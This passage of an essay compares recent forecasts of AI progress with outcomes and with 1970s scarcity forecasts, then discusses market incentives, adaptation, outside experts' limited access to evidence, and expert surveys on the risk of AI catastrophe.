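Forecasts of AI's abilities have mostly erred in the opposite direction from the 1970s forecasts of shortage. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored the predictions of the previous 18 months:

| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Todd, score on the FrontierMath test | 32 percent by the end of 2026 | 94 percent by September 2026 |
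| Todd, score on a difficult programming test | 23 percent by the end of 2026 | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters, task length at 80 percent reliability | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters, yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| *AI 2027*, yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
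| AI researchers in December 2024, solution of a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting political events, were among the furthest off. AI experts did better but still predicted slower progress than occurred, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on total output and employment by now.

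AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to contradict Todd, but Todd's comparison is the better guide to what forecasters in general expected. The site collects the most prominent predictions, which tend to be extreme. Four of the five forecasts it had settled by September had failed, including Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

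The record so far concerns AI's capabilities and does not show whether AI will cause a catastrophe. A forecaster can be right about how fast a technology improves and wrong about what it will do to people. *The Limits to Growth*, for example, was nearly right about carbon dioxide in 2000, but this did not confirm its forecast of collapse. The record does weaken one common reason for complacency, the belief that superhuman AI is far off. Pessimists Archive doubted in 2023 that anyone was close to building such a system, and most of the evidence since then has gone against that view.

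### Prices, adaptation and outside experts

In the 1970s the economists' best argument was that scarcity raises prices, which in turn reduce the scarcity. Nothing similar slows AI down. More capable systems earn more money, which funds still more capable ones. If these systems also create a small risk of killing everyone, the price customers pay does not reflect that risk. AI risk is therefore more like atmospheric pollution, which Nordhaus thought markets would not prevent, than like a copper shortage. *Pacing the Frontier* describes the result from inside the industry, where no company can slow down alone without falling behind.

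That leaves deliberate adaptation, on which Jahoda and the Sussex group had relied. High prices prompted people to adapt to scarce oil over more than a decade. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that experts consider a deadly AI catastrophe five times as likely if progress is rapid as if it is slow. Optimists and pessimists agreed that speed raises the risk by leaving society less time to respond, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before one killed a tenth of humanity. The Meadows team and the Sussex researchers had also argued about whether societies notice a danger before it is too late to respond. With AI, this could play out in a few years.

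Outside experts are also in a weaker position than they were in the 1970s. Demographers had their own figures on births, and economists had theirs on ore prices, so they could test World3's assumptions without help from MIT. But much of the evidence that AI is speeding up research comes from the companies doing the research. Outsiders can ask for it, as METR does, but they cannot collect it from public statistics.

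Economists may have more to contribute on how people will respond. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that forecasters who were right about AI's technical progress have been much less accurate about politics, economics and culture, which will increasingly determine how AI turns out. On the political side, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61 percent of surveyed national security professionals put the chance of an AI catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. One respondent still expected safety to "continue to occupy a back seat".
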